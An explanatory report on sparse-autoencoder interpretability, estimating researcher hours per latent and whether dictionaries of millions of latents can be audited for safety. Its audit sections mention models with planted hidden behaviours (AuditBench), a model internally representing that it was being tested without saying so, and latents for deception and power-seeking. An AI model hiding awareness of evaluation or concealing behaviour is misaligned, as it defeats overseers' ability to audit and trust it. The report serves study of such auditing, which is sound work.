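# Researcher hours per sparse autoencoder latent, and whether dictionaries of millions of latents can be audited

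## Sparse autoencoders, latents and safety audits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few units, called latents, drawn from a large set called a dictionary. Many latents track something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have therefore used dictionaries to look for signs of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Whether anyone could examine a whole dictionary depends on how many latents it has and how long it takes to understand each one.

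### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, in an image model, is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Because of such neurons, OpenAI had poor results in 2023 when it tried to interpret the older model GPT-2 by having GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

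The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input ("features") than it has neurons. It cannot give each feature its own neuron, so it spreads features over shared neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this counting argument and illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is an arrow of length 1, spaced 120 degrees from the others, and an input is the sum of the arrows for the colours present. The reading for red is the projection of that sum onto the red arrow. If only red is present, the reading is 1. If only green is present, it is −0.5, and a rule that sets negative readings to zero removes the error. If both are present, the red reading is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

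Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn schemes of this kind by themselves. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but began to store extra ones at overlapping angles when the features were sparse.

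None of this proves that superposition is why real neurons are hard to read. Bricken and colleagues describe how a neuron can come to respond to several features without it. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and each input has exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. A neuron that is on only for the first feature identifies the next token in a quarter of cases and leaves three candidates in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A neuron that is on for two of the features always leaves two candidates, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours this mixed neuron because its loss is lower. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model.

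Some researchers now doubt that neurons are as hard to interpret as once assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary audits, that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The older OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to weak tools and older architectures, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. If these claims are right, there is less reason to train a separate dictionary. Most of the difficulty of auditing so many units would remain, since a large model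 also has a great many neurons.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

An SAE approximates an activation vector x like this:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector called the bias. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ, which is also fixed once training ends, and an activity fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive and changes from token to token. In the simplest design, the SAE computes the activity by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. The constant sets how large the weighted sum must be before the activity rises above zero.

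For a toy example, take a layer only four numbers wide and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The model is reading "They have closed the Golden Gate Bridge" and has reached the last token. Latent 212, which tracks the bridge, has activity 6. Latent 1,940, which tracks closures and cancellations, has activity 2, and latent 3,077, which tracks proper names, has activity 1. The other 4,093 are at zero and drop out of the sum, which leaves:

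(0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) = (4.5, 6.0, 1.8, −0.5)

If the true activation vector was (4.4, 6.1, 1.8, −0.3), the SAE's reconstruction is close but not exact. Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to reduce the sum of the squared error of the reconstruction (0.06 here) and a penalty on the total activity of the latents (6 + 2 + 1 = 9, times a constant that the researchers choose). Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, and no single latent would need to mean anything.

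In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model then in public use. They found that fewer than 300 of each SAE's million or more latents were active on an average token. Each SAE covers one place in the model, so covering several layers takes a collection of dictionaries, called a suite.

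Many papers call these units "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because researchers are trying to establish whether an SAE's units match the features that the model itself uses. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so that number is not a fact about the model. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares it to a knob that sets the resolution. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

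During training, some latents stop being active on any input. These are called dead, and the rest are called live. Bricken and colleagues checked for dead latents during training and reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, which was true of about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest. The number of live latents is therefore a better measure of how much there is to examine than the total, but it depends on the sample. A latent that tracks something that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead, even though it might track a rare trigger that a safety auditor would care about.

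### Looking at a latent, and changing it

Researchers usually view a latent on a dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence about it. The dashboards of Bricken and colleagues show passages that activate the latent, with tokens coloured by activation strength, and list the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dictionaries from many groups, including Alibaba's Qwen Scope and an SAE that the company Goodfire trained for the model Llama 3.3 70B.

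A short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", often appears above the evidence, and a language model has usually written it from the examples. Labels are quick to read but leave things out. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is also weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist sights. The examples can also mislead when they show only the strongest activity. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which the top examples for random directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons.

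A dashboard of text examples also shows only when a latent is active. The SAE learned its directions from activations alone, so a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a latent, researchers change the latent's activity and observe the output. To set latent i to a value v, they add (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ to the activation vector and run the rest of the model on the result. Setting v to zero is called ablation. In the toy example, ablating the bridge latent changes (4.4, 6.1, 1.8, −0.3) to (0.8, 1.3, 1.8, −0.3). Setting v to another value, often far above the normal range, is called steering, though some papers use the terms "clamping" or "pinning" the latent.

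When Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent for Arabic script, their model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. Templeton and colleagues steered the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activity, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the activity of their latent for code errors made the model answer a correct program with an invented error message, and pushing it well below zero made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. This is good evidence that the latent affects how the model handles bugs, but gathering it took several experiments, including checks that the latent was active on bugs in other programming languages and inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose.

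### Finding a problem and ruling one out

In a safety audit, an auditor examines a model for dangerous behaviour, goals or knowledge. The auditor may want to find a problem or to justify the claim that there is none. Dictionaries are much better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out.

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour can run the model and examine only the latents that activate. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, and one of its tools uses the Goodfire SAE. The tool runs the suspect model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then filters out tokens whose latents don't form a coherent set, as well as latents that concern only syntax. An AI agent receives the remaining latents with their labels. This method skips latents that were inactive on those prompts, which doesn't matter if an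 active one reveals the hidden behaviour.

Methods that use no dictionary can also support a partial audit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to turn activation vectors into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. Each case is a valid finding even if the rest of the model has not been examined. An investigation after an incident can be even narrower, because the auditor already knows which moment to examine.

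One of the original hopes for this line of work was nevertheless to rule out behaviours such as deliberate deception. Elhage and colleagues thought that a complete list of a model's features would be a large step towards confidence that it will never behave in such ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that people can currently discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, only by stumbling on them or trying them, but that looking inside the model might let people block all jailbreaks systematically. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the strategy as going through every feature and checking whether it is safe, and casts doubt on the view of neural networks that the strategy assumes.

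An auditor can show that a model has a dangerous mechanism by finding one, but showing that it has none requires accounting for everything in the model. An auditor who has checked 990,000 latents out of a million and found them all harmless still needs an argument about the remaining 10,000. That argument might be that the checked latents are representative, or that a quick test had already picked out the ones worth checking. To support the narrower claim that a model did nothing deceptive on a particular set of prompts, an auditor could check only the latents active on those prompts.

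Ruling out bad behaviour also requires studying each latent in more depth. Elhage and colleagues note that a model which represents the world will represent bad behaviour too, so an auditor cannot expect to find no latents for deception. The auditor would instead want to show that these latents play no part in certain computations. Templeton and colleagues caution similarly about the latents they found for lying and power-seeking, since a model can represent lies without producing any. The label "deception" does not show whether a latent only represents deception or also helps the model deceive.

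Large laboratories have recently moved away from trying to list all of a model's features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to decompose models fully towards present-day safety work, including investigating misbehaviour after it happens. The work that now gets priority is closer to finding problems than to ruling them out, though Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool in June 2026.

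No one has come near the complete list in practice either. Bricken and colleagues made their most careful case for four latents out of a dictionary of 4,096, which track Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 text encoding, and said they had picked ones that were easy to analyse. Templeton and colleagues studied a somewhat longer list of latents in dictionaries of up to 34 million, and said that exploring so many was still an open problem. Researchers therefore rigorously understand only a handful of latents. How many hours did each of these take, and could any amount of labour, or any shortcut, extend that understanding to a whole dictionary?

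## What an in-depth investigation of one latent tests, and how long it takes

How long it takes to understand a latent depends on what counts as understanding it. Bricken and colleagues set out an explicit standard. For each of the four latents they studied closely, they tried to establish five claims:

1. When the latent is active, the concept is usually present (specificity).
2. When the concept is present, the latent is usually active (sensitivity).
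3. The latent changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept.
4. No single neuron does the same job.
5. A dictionary trained on a different model contains a similar latent.

Parts of this standard go back to work on image models. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons that respond to curves at different angles. The paper argued that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. It also argued that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that any second function would have to be rare.

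A latent can be specific to a concept without being sensitive to it. One that is active on half of all Arabic text and on nothing else has perfect specificity for Arabic but only 50% sensitivity. A latent that is active on every script except the Latin alphabet has perfect sensitivity to Arabic but poor specificity. If a latent labelled "deception" has poor specificity, it gives an auditor false alarms or has a second function that the label hides. If it has poor sensitivity, the model could deceive someone while the latent stays at zero, so inactivity would be weak evidence of honesty.

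### The work behind the five claims

To check the first two claims, a researcher needs an independent way to tell whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues wrote a computed test for each of their concepts. It gives a string of text s this score:

log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

The numerator is the probability of the string if the text is of the right kind, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. For DNA, the calculation treats a sequence as random letters from A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. The string "ACGT" then has probability (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256. Suppose the model splits it into two tokens, each of which makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training data. The denominator is the product of those frequencies, 1 in 10 billion. The string is therefore about 39 million times more likely as DNA than as ordinary text, and its score is about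 17.5. Any string with a score above zero counts as DNA.

The test for Arabic relied on Unicode, the standard that gives each script its own blocks of character codes. The researchers then did the following work on the Arabic-script latent.

| Claim | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Compare the latent's activity with the script test | Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active |
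| Sensitivity | Correlate activity with the test over 40 million tokens; read passages where the latent is inactive | Correlation of 0.74; the latent misses the common prefix "al-" |
| Effects on output | Calculate which output tokens the latent favours; ablate it; force it to its highest observed activity | All three fit the description |
| No equivalent neuron | Search the neurons' top 20 examples; study the neuron with the most similar activity | One neuron has a single Arabic example; the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages |
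| Second model | Search a dictionary from a model that started from different random weights | A latent whose activity correlates at 0.91 |

Some of these steps were easier than they would be in a larger model. The model had only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output was close to linear, and the researchers could find which tokens it made more likely by multiplying its direction by the model's later weights. They also ablated the latent on real text, because the effect might be too small to matter, or the latent might be active only where other latents had already made those tokens very unlikely. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and checked what it wrote when they forced the latent to its maximum.

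Software produced most of the numbers in the table and could do so for any latent that has a test. Working out why a number is low takes longer. The correlation between activity and test was 0.80 for the DNA latent, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attributed the base64 result mostly to a test that was too broad, since hexadecimal strings also pass it and the dictionary has a different latent for those. For DNA, they read examples on which the latent and the test disagreed, and the latent was right in all but two. The test had rejected "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space.

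Gaps in sensitivity also take time to explain. Where the main Arabic latent missed the prefix "al-", another latent specific to Arabic script was active, and a third is active on the first token of characters that the model splits into two tokens. An investigator who finds a gap like this also has to study the neighbouring latents, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the concept is missing from the model or split across several latents.

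The latent's specificity depends on how strongly it is active. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which the latent's activity is above 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Strong activity influences the output more, so Bricken and colleagues care most about specificity there. An auditor could reasonably do the same, but would risk missing anything that shows up only as weak activity.

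### Which of the claims an auditor needs

The claim about neurons was meant to show that the SAE had found something new. Testing it takes little researcher time, because a computer can compare many latents with every neuron at once. Templeton and colleagues did this for a random subset of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. But whether a neuron duplicates a latent doesn't affect how safe or dangerous the latent is, so an auditor could skip this step.

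Cammarata's essay gives an example relevant to the third claim. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool used to study it used only the text before each token. The supposedly unrelated cases were often places where "boat" was the next word. A researcher who studies only what activates a latent, and not what it helps to predict, can make the same mistake.

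The claim about a second model gives some assurance that the latent is not an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues could test it because one-layer models take little compute to train. Training a second frontier model for this purpose would be hard to justify, although an auditor could still train a second dictionary on the same model.

That leaves specificity, sensitivity and effects on output, and an auditor who wants to rule something out needs all three. Published work on large models has not fully met even this reduced standard. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish only specificity and influence on behaviour for the latents they presented as clear examples. They found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, and any such collection reflects what the researcher thinks the latent means. If the latent responds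 to something narrower than its description, it will miss many of the texts for that harmless reason. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent on each one. This is encouraging, but a few sentences that name the bridge are a much smaller test than 40 million tokens with a score for each.

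### Errors in code, an abstract concept

A program can identify Arabic text by its Unicode characters, but no similar rule identifies text about fantasy games, which Bricken and colleagues give as an example of a harder case. Templeton and colleagues found that computed tests did not work for abstract concepts. For their simpler latents, they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated each latent matched its description, and they checked some of the ratings by hand. For the code-error latent, they designed a series of experiments.

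They started with a short Python function that adds two numbers, in which someone had misspelt a variable as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously once the misspelt name appeared. From this example alone, the latent could be responding to something specific to Python, spelling mistakes of any kind, misspelt names in code, or programming errors in general.

To separate these, the researchers first tried similar bugs in C and Scheme. The latent was active on both, so it was not specific to Python. Next they tried spelling mistakes in ordinary English prose, and the latent stayed inactive, which ruled out a general detector of misspellings. Then they tried code that had errors but no misspellings, such as a division by zero and a function call with invalid input, and the latent was active again. They also read dataset passages that activated the latent and found more kinds of error.

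The researchers concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, and they made a good case that it is specific to such errors. They left its sensitivity open, since they did not claim that it covers every kind of code error and suspected that many other latents represent other errors.

This evidence did not show that the model uses the latent, so the researchers tested it by steering. They made the model invent an error and overlook a real one. They also took the faulty code, added the prompt that Python displays when it is waiting for a new line, and set the latent's activation far below zero. The model then rewrote the function without the bug. They call this result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt. Such results make an investigation take much longer, since someone has to find a prompt that works and then test how far the effect extends.

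Several of the passages that activate the latent most strongly come from code that is meant to fail, with names such as "thisFunctionCrashes". The misspelt variable shows that the latent does not depend on such names, but the experiments do not show whether it responds differently to honest mistakes and to flaws planted on purpose. A safety audit might depend on that distinction, and testing for it would require another set of programs, written in matched pairs.

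The programs written for this latent wouldn't help much with the next one either. The same researchers studied a latent for functions that add numbers. They defined a function called "bar" and checked that the latent was active on the name when the function added its inputs and inactive when it multiplied them. Then they had "bar" call a second function that did the adding, and the latent was still active. Finally, they steered the latent on code that involved no addition, and the model behaved as if someone had asked it to add. The software for running these experiments was probably the same as before, but someone had to think up every test afresh, so better tools shorten an investigation only up to a point.

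### What researchers have reported about time

Interpretability papers seldom give the hours behind a result. *Curve Detectors* has the most direct statement. The researchers expected to need a week to understand the curve family, but they spent months. A 40-hour week divided among the family's ten neurons would have been 4 hours each. If "months" meant three months of one researcher's time, the total is 500 hours, or 50 hours per neuron. The paper lists six authors, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

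Much of that time went into inventing techniques that others could reuse, and the researchers kept going because they enjoyed what they were finding. They reported that they understood the basics of the neurons at first glance, and that a complete investigation would fill a book. Studying the same ten neurons could therefore take anywhere from seconds to years, depending on when the researcher stops.

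In that study, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. At 10 to 30 seconds per image, this would have taken between two and seven hours for one neuron. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The labels agreed well with the neuron's strong activity, but when the researchers weighted all the activity by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of it. The labelling did not settle how specific the neuron was, because many of the remaining images contained subtle curves that the researchers found only by visualising what had driven the neuron in each image.

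There is some evidence from language models too. In the winter of 2023–24, a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spent a two-week sprint on case studies of five SAE latents in models with one or two layers. That comes to 16 hours per latent for each person who worked full time. The team was also developing a new method, so a sixth latent would presumably have taken less time. But it mostly studied how earlier parts of the model compute each latent, which none of the five claims covers. In the usual examples, one latent seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, which is common in code, but tracing its inputs showed that it was also active on a Hindi character.

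Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuit behind a model's response to a prompt of only tens of words. A circuit is a network of many interacting latents, so the time per latent is much shorter. But the researcher needs to know only what each latent contributes to that one response, and can ignore what it does elsewhere.

Bricken and colleagues ran one of the quicker tests, a scoring exercise to find out whether a typical latent is readable. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Jermyn wrote a description of each unit based on its examples and favoured output tokens, then awarded up to 3 points for confidence in the description, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the output tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of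 14. To avoid judging units by their strongest examples, the researchers divided each unit's activity into 11 intervals of strength and scored intervals separately.

They called this approach "labor intensive" and stopped after 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. They did not say how long it took. At five minutes per interval, it would have taken about 34 hours, or 13 minutes per unit. The median interval for a latent scored 12, and the median for a neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. That is a useful result for so little time per unit, but the scoring did not include ablation, steering or a search for texts that should activate the latent but don't.

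A more recent project, Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents*, came closer to a full investigation. Interpretability researchers wrote explanations for 27 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and steer the model. According to the project, a person usually collects strong and weak examples and the favoured output tokens, then forms a hypothesis. They then write texts that should and shouldn't activate the latent, steer the model, and revise the explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest examples often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker activity, which makes up more than 98% of the total, is much noisier, so looking only at the top examples saves a lot of time but leaves out nearly all the cases in which the latent is active.

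### Tools that researchers build once

The work behind a published study includes building tools that nobody has to build again. The list of contributions in the paper by Bricken and colleagues shows that one person built the interface for browsing latents and another built the software for large-scale ablation. Others developed the activity plots, the comparison of output weights and the code for generating text with a latent forced on. The list also names seven people who took part in a push to analyse many latents in detail.

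Suppose the tools took five person-years, or 10,000 hours, to build. That is 2,500 hours per latent if they are used on four latents, but only 36 seconds per latent if they are used on a million. The time needed to audit a large dictionary therefore depends mainly on how long each additional latent takes once everything is in place. That time should fall a little with practice. The DNA analysis, for example, closely follows the Arabic one.

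One run of the model over 40 million tokens can also record the activity of every latent in the dictionary, and the comparison with neurons can be run in bulk. Researchers still need to use judgement on each latent to form a description, think of rival descriptions, choose tests that distinguish between them and interpret unexpected results.

### An estimate, task by task

The table below estimates this remaining time for one researcher with good tools but no AI agents. It assumes 30 seconds to judge whether a passage fits a description, 3 minutes to write or find a test text and run it, and 10 minutes to set up a steering or ablation experiment and read the results. The numbers in brackets are how many passages, texts and experiments fit into that time.

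| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read examples across the range of activity and form a description | 15 min | 1 h | 3 h |
| Specificity: judge passages on which the latent is active | 15 min (30) | 2.5 h (300) | 8 h (960) |
| Sensitivity: test texts that contain the concept, and near misses | 10 min (3) | 2 h (40) | 10 h (200) |
| Effects: steer and ablate on chosen prompts | 10 min (1) | 2.5 h (15) | 10 h (60) |
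| Compare with neurons and neighbouring latents | 5 min | 30 min | 1 h |
| Follow up surprises, get a second opinion, write up | 5 min | 1.5 h | 8 h |
| Total | 1 h | 10 h | 40 h |

The more passages a researcher reads, the rarer the exceptions they are likely to notice. If 300 randomly chosen passages all fit the description, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the latent's active tokens are exceptions. With 30 passages, that limit rises to about 10%. Even at 1%, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 could have a second function that appears once in a million tokens, and a safety auditor might care about that function.

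One hour is realistic for a latent like the Hebrew one, where a ready-made test covers most of the checking, or for a latent too mundane to investigate further. Any other latent needs more than an hour to meet the full standard. With one steering experiment and three test texts, the researcher gets a well-checked description and some indication of the latent's effects.

The middle column roughly matches what Templeton and colleagues report for the code-error latent. They describe a handful of test programs, some English prose, a read through the dataset examples and three steering experiments. That work would fit into 10 hours, but it might not if we included failed attempts, which papers tend to leave out. The 40-hour column allows about as much labelling as the curve study did for one neuron, and enough test texts to provide some evidence about sensitivity. An auditor who suspects that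 a latent contributes to deception should spend at least this long on it.

The rest of this report assumes that an in-depth investigation of one latent takes 10 hours, with 1 hour and 40 hours as the low and high cases. Nobody seems to have measured this by giving researchers good tools and a random set of latents and timing them, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment. The assumption is consistent with the scattered evidence, falling between the 4 hours per neuron that the curve researchers planned and the 50 or more that they spent, and somewhat below the 16 hours of the MATS sprint. But those studies had different aims, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

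The average time for a random latent might be lower because some latents are similar to one another. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, who worked on the curve study, said that symmetry had simplified the curve circuits by a factor of 50. The curve neurons are rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one largely understands the rest. Dictionaries also contain groups of similar latents. In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. An investigator could describe them together and spend a few minutes on each. This would probably save less time than it did for curves, because latents for "the" in physics texts and in mathematics texts are not related by anything as exact as a rotation, and someone would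 have to check that the shared description fits each one.

The average may also be higher, because the latents in published studies are mostly ones that a researcher found clear or interesting. A random latent may have no short description that fits, and an investigator can spend days on it without reaching a conclusion. The high scores in the rubric study suggest that such latents were not typical of a one-layer model, but the scores came from a reading exercise and excluded the rarest latents, almost none of which the researchers could interpret. An audit would also need a rule for when to give up on a latent, and any latents abandoned under that rule would remain unexplained.

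## The hours needed for dictionaries of millions of latents

At 10 hours per latent, the labour needed to audit a dictionary depends on its size, and published dictionaries range from a few hundred latents to tens of millions.

### Dictionary sizes since 2023

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely in October 2023 had 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis of typical latents, which left 3,636. They also trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the same small model.

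In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Excluding dead latents, the dictionaries have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million.

A month later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes a comparable dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Only 7% were dead, so about 15 million were live, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary. In the researchers' tests, up to 90% of latents died without precautions, and two changes prevented most of this. They initialized the weights that detect each latent to match the direction that the latent adds. They also trained the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

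Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With the same number of latents active at a time, a larger model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. Auditors of future models should therefore expect more latents, unless they accept a less accurate reconstruction.

### One dictionary or a whole suite

The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each describe one layer. An auditor who wants to cover a whole model has to count differently.

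Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, using a total of 30 million latents across all layers. The latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of certain parts of the model from their input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes transcoders for the same model with totals from 300,000 to 30 million latents, so the total was again the researchers' choice.

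Google's open suite for its Gemma 3 models instead has many separate dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at three places in every layer, with either about 16,000 or 262,000 latents each. Four layers of each model also have a dictionary of about a million latents. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers, so it has 186 such places. One dictionary of 262,000 latents at each place makes 49 million latents. Google trained each size at two levels of sparsity, so the full set for this model has more than 100 million latents, not counting the extra dictionaries for the four layers or the separate set for the chat version.

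An auditor wouldn't need all 100 million latents, because two dictionaries for the same place are alternative descriptions of the same activations. The 49 million are harder to reduce. Some repeat one another, since a concept can persist from layer to layer. McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers and found latents that represented more or less the same concept. They list matching latents across layers as an open problem, so nobody can yet say how many distinct latents the suite contains.

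Individual dictionaries in recent open suites are often much smaller than Anthropic's were in 2024. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an interpretation method on Qwen Scope dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. Each dictionary had about 33,000 latents. The model has 28 layers, so one such dictionary per layer would total about 900,000 latents.

### The argument against a full audit by hand

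The case that people could never audit a large dictionary by hand has four premises:

1. A full audit requires an in-depth understanding of every latent that could matter to safety.
2. Nobody knows beforehand which latents those are, so every live latent needs an investigation.
3. Each investigation takes h hours of human work.
4. For a dictionary with N live latents, N × h is more hours than any workforce can supply.

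If all four are true, a full audit by hand is impossible. Random sampling and selection by safety relevance are attempts to avoid investigating every latent, and AI agents might replace the human hours. The claim about the workforce is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The number of person-years is N × h ÷ 2,000, which gives these results:

| Latents to investigate | Number | 1 hour each | 10 hours each | 40 hours each |
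|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 2023 | 3,636 | 1.8 | 18 | 73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one layer | 33,000 | 17 | 165 | 660 |
| Gemma 3 27B, one place in one layer | 262,000 | 131 | 1,310 | 5,240 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest dictionary | 1 million | 500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary | 12 million | 6,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| GPT-4, one layer | 15 million | 7,500 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
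| Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | 30 million | 15,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, all layers and places | 49 million | 24,500 | 245,000 | 980,000 |

The numbers for Qwen, Gemma and Haiku include any dead latents, so they are somewhat too high.

Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people in May 2024. If all of them had spent a year only investigating latents, they would have had 36,000 hours, or about 11 seconds for each live latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary. At 10 hours per latent, they could have investigated 3,600 latents, almost exactly the number of usable latents in the 2023 dictionary. Investigating every live latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary would have taken them more than 3,000 years at that rate, and more than 300 years at 1 hour per latent.

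Templeton and colleagues wrote, "Our SAEs contain too many features to inspect exhaustively." They searched for latents of interest, mostly by running the model on chosen prompts and looking at which latents were active. In their list of open problems, they described the number of latents and circuits as a challenge that would remain even if SAEs worked perfectly, which some people call the "scalability problem". Bricken and colleagues had raised the same problem in 2023, when their main dictionary was thousands of times smaller.

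Circuits make the problem larger than the table suggests. A dictionary of 12 million latents has about 72 trillion pairs, and any pair might interact. Most pairs probably don't matter, but Ameisen and colleagues found that a single short prompt can involve millions of connections among active latents.

### Leaving out dead latents

The easiest way to reduce N is to skip dead latents, which the table already excludes for the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, this cuts the work by almost two thirds.

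That reduction is mostly a sign of inefficient training. Templeton and colleagues expected better methods to produce fewer dead latents, and OpenAI's results suggest they were right. If better training had left only 7% of the 34 million latents dead, 31 million would have been live, and auditing them at 10 hours each would have taken about 156,000 person-years instead of 60,000.

An auditor could also skip latents that are very rarely active, as Bricken and colleagues did with 292 of theirs. This would save 7% of the work in that dictionary, but it would also exclude the latents most likely to track a rare trigger, so it is a poor way to save time in a safety audit.

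### Why larger dictionaries split latents

The groups of similar latents in large dictionaries come mainly from what Bricken and colleagues called "feature splitting." When they trained a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower latents often replaced a single broad one.

The clearest example is base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

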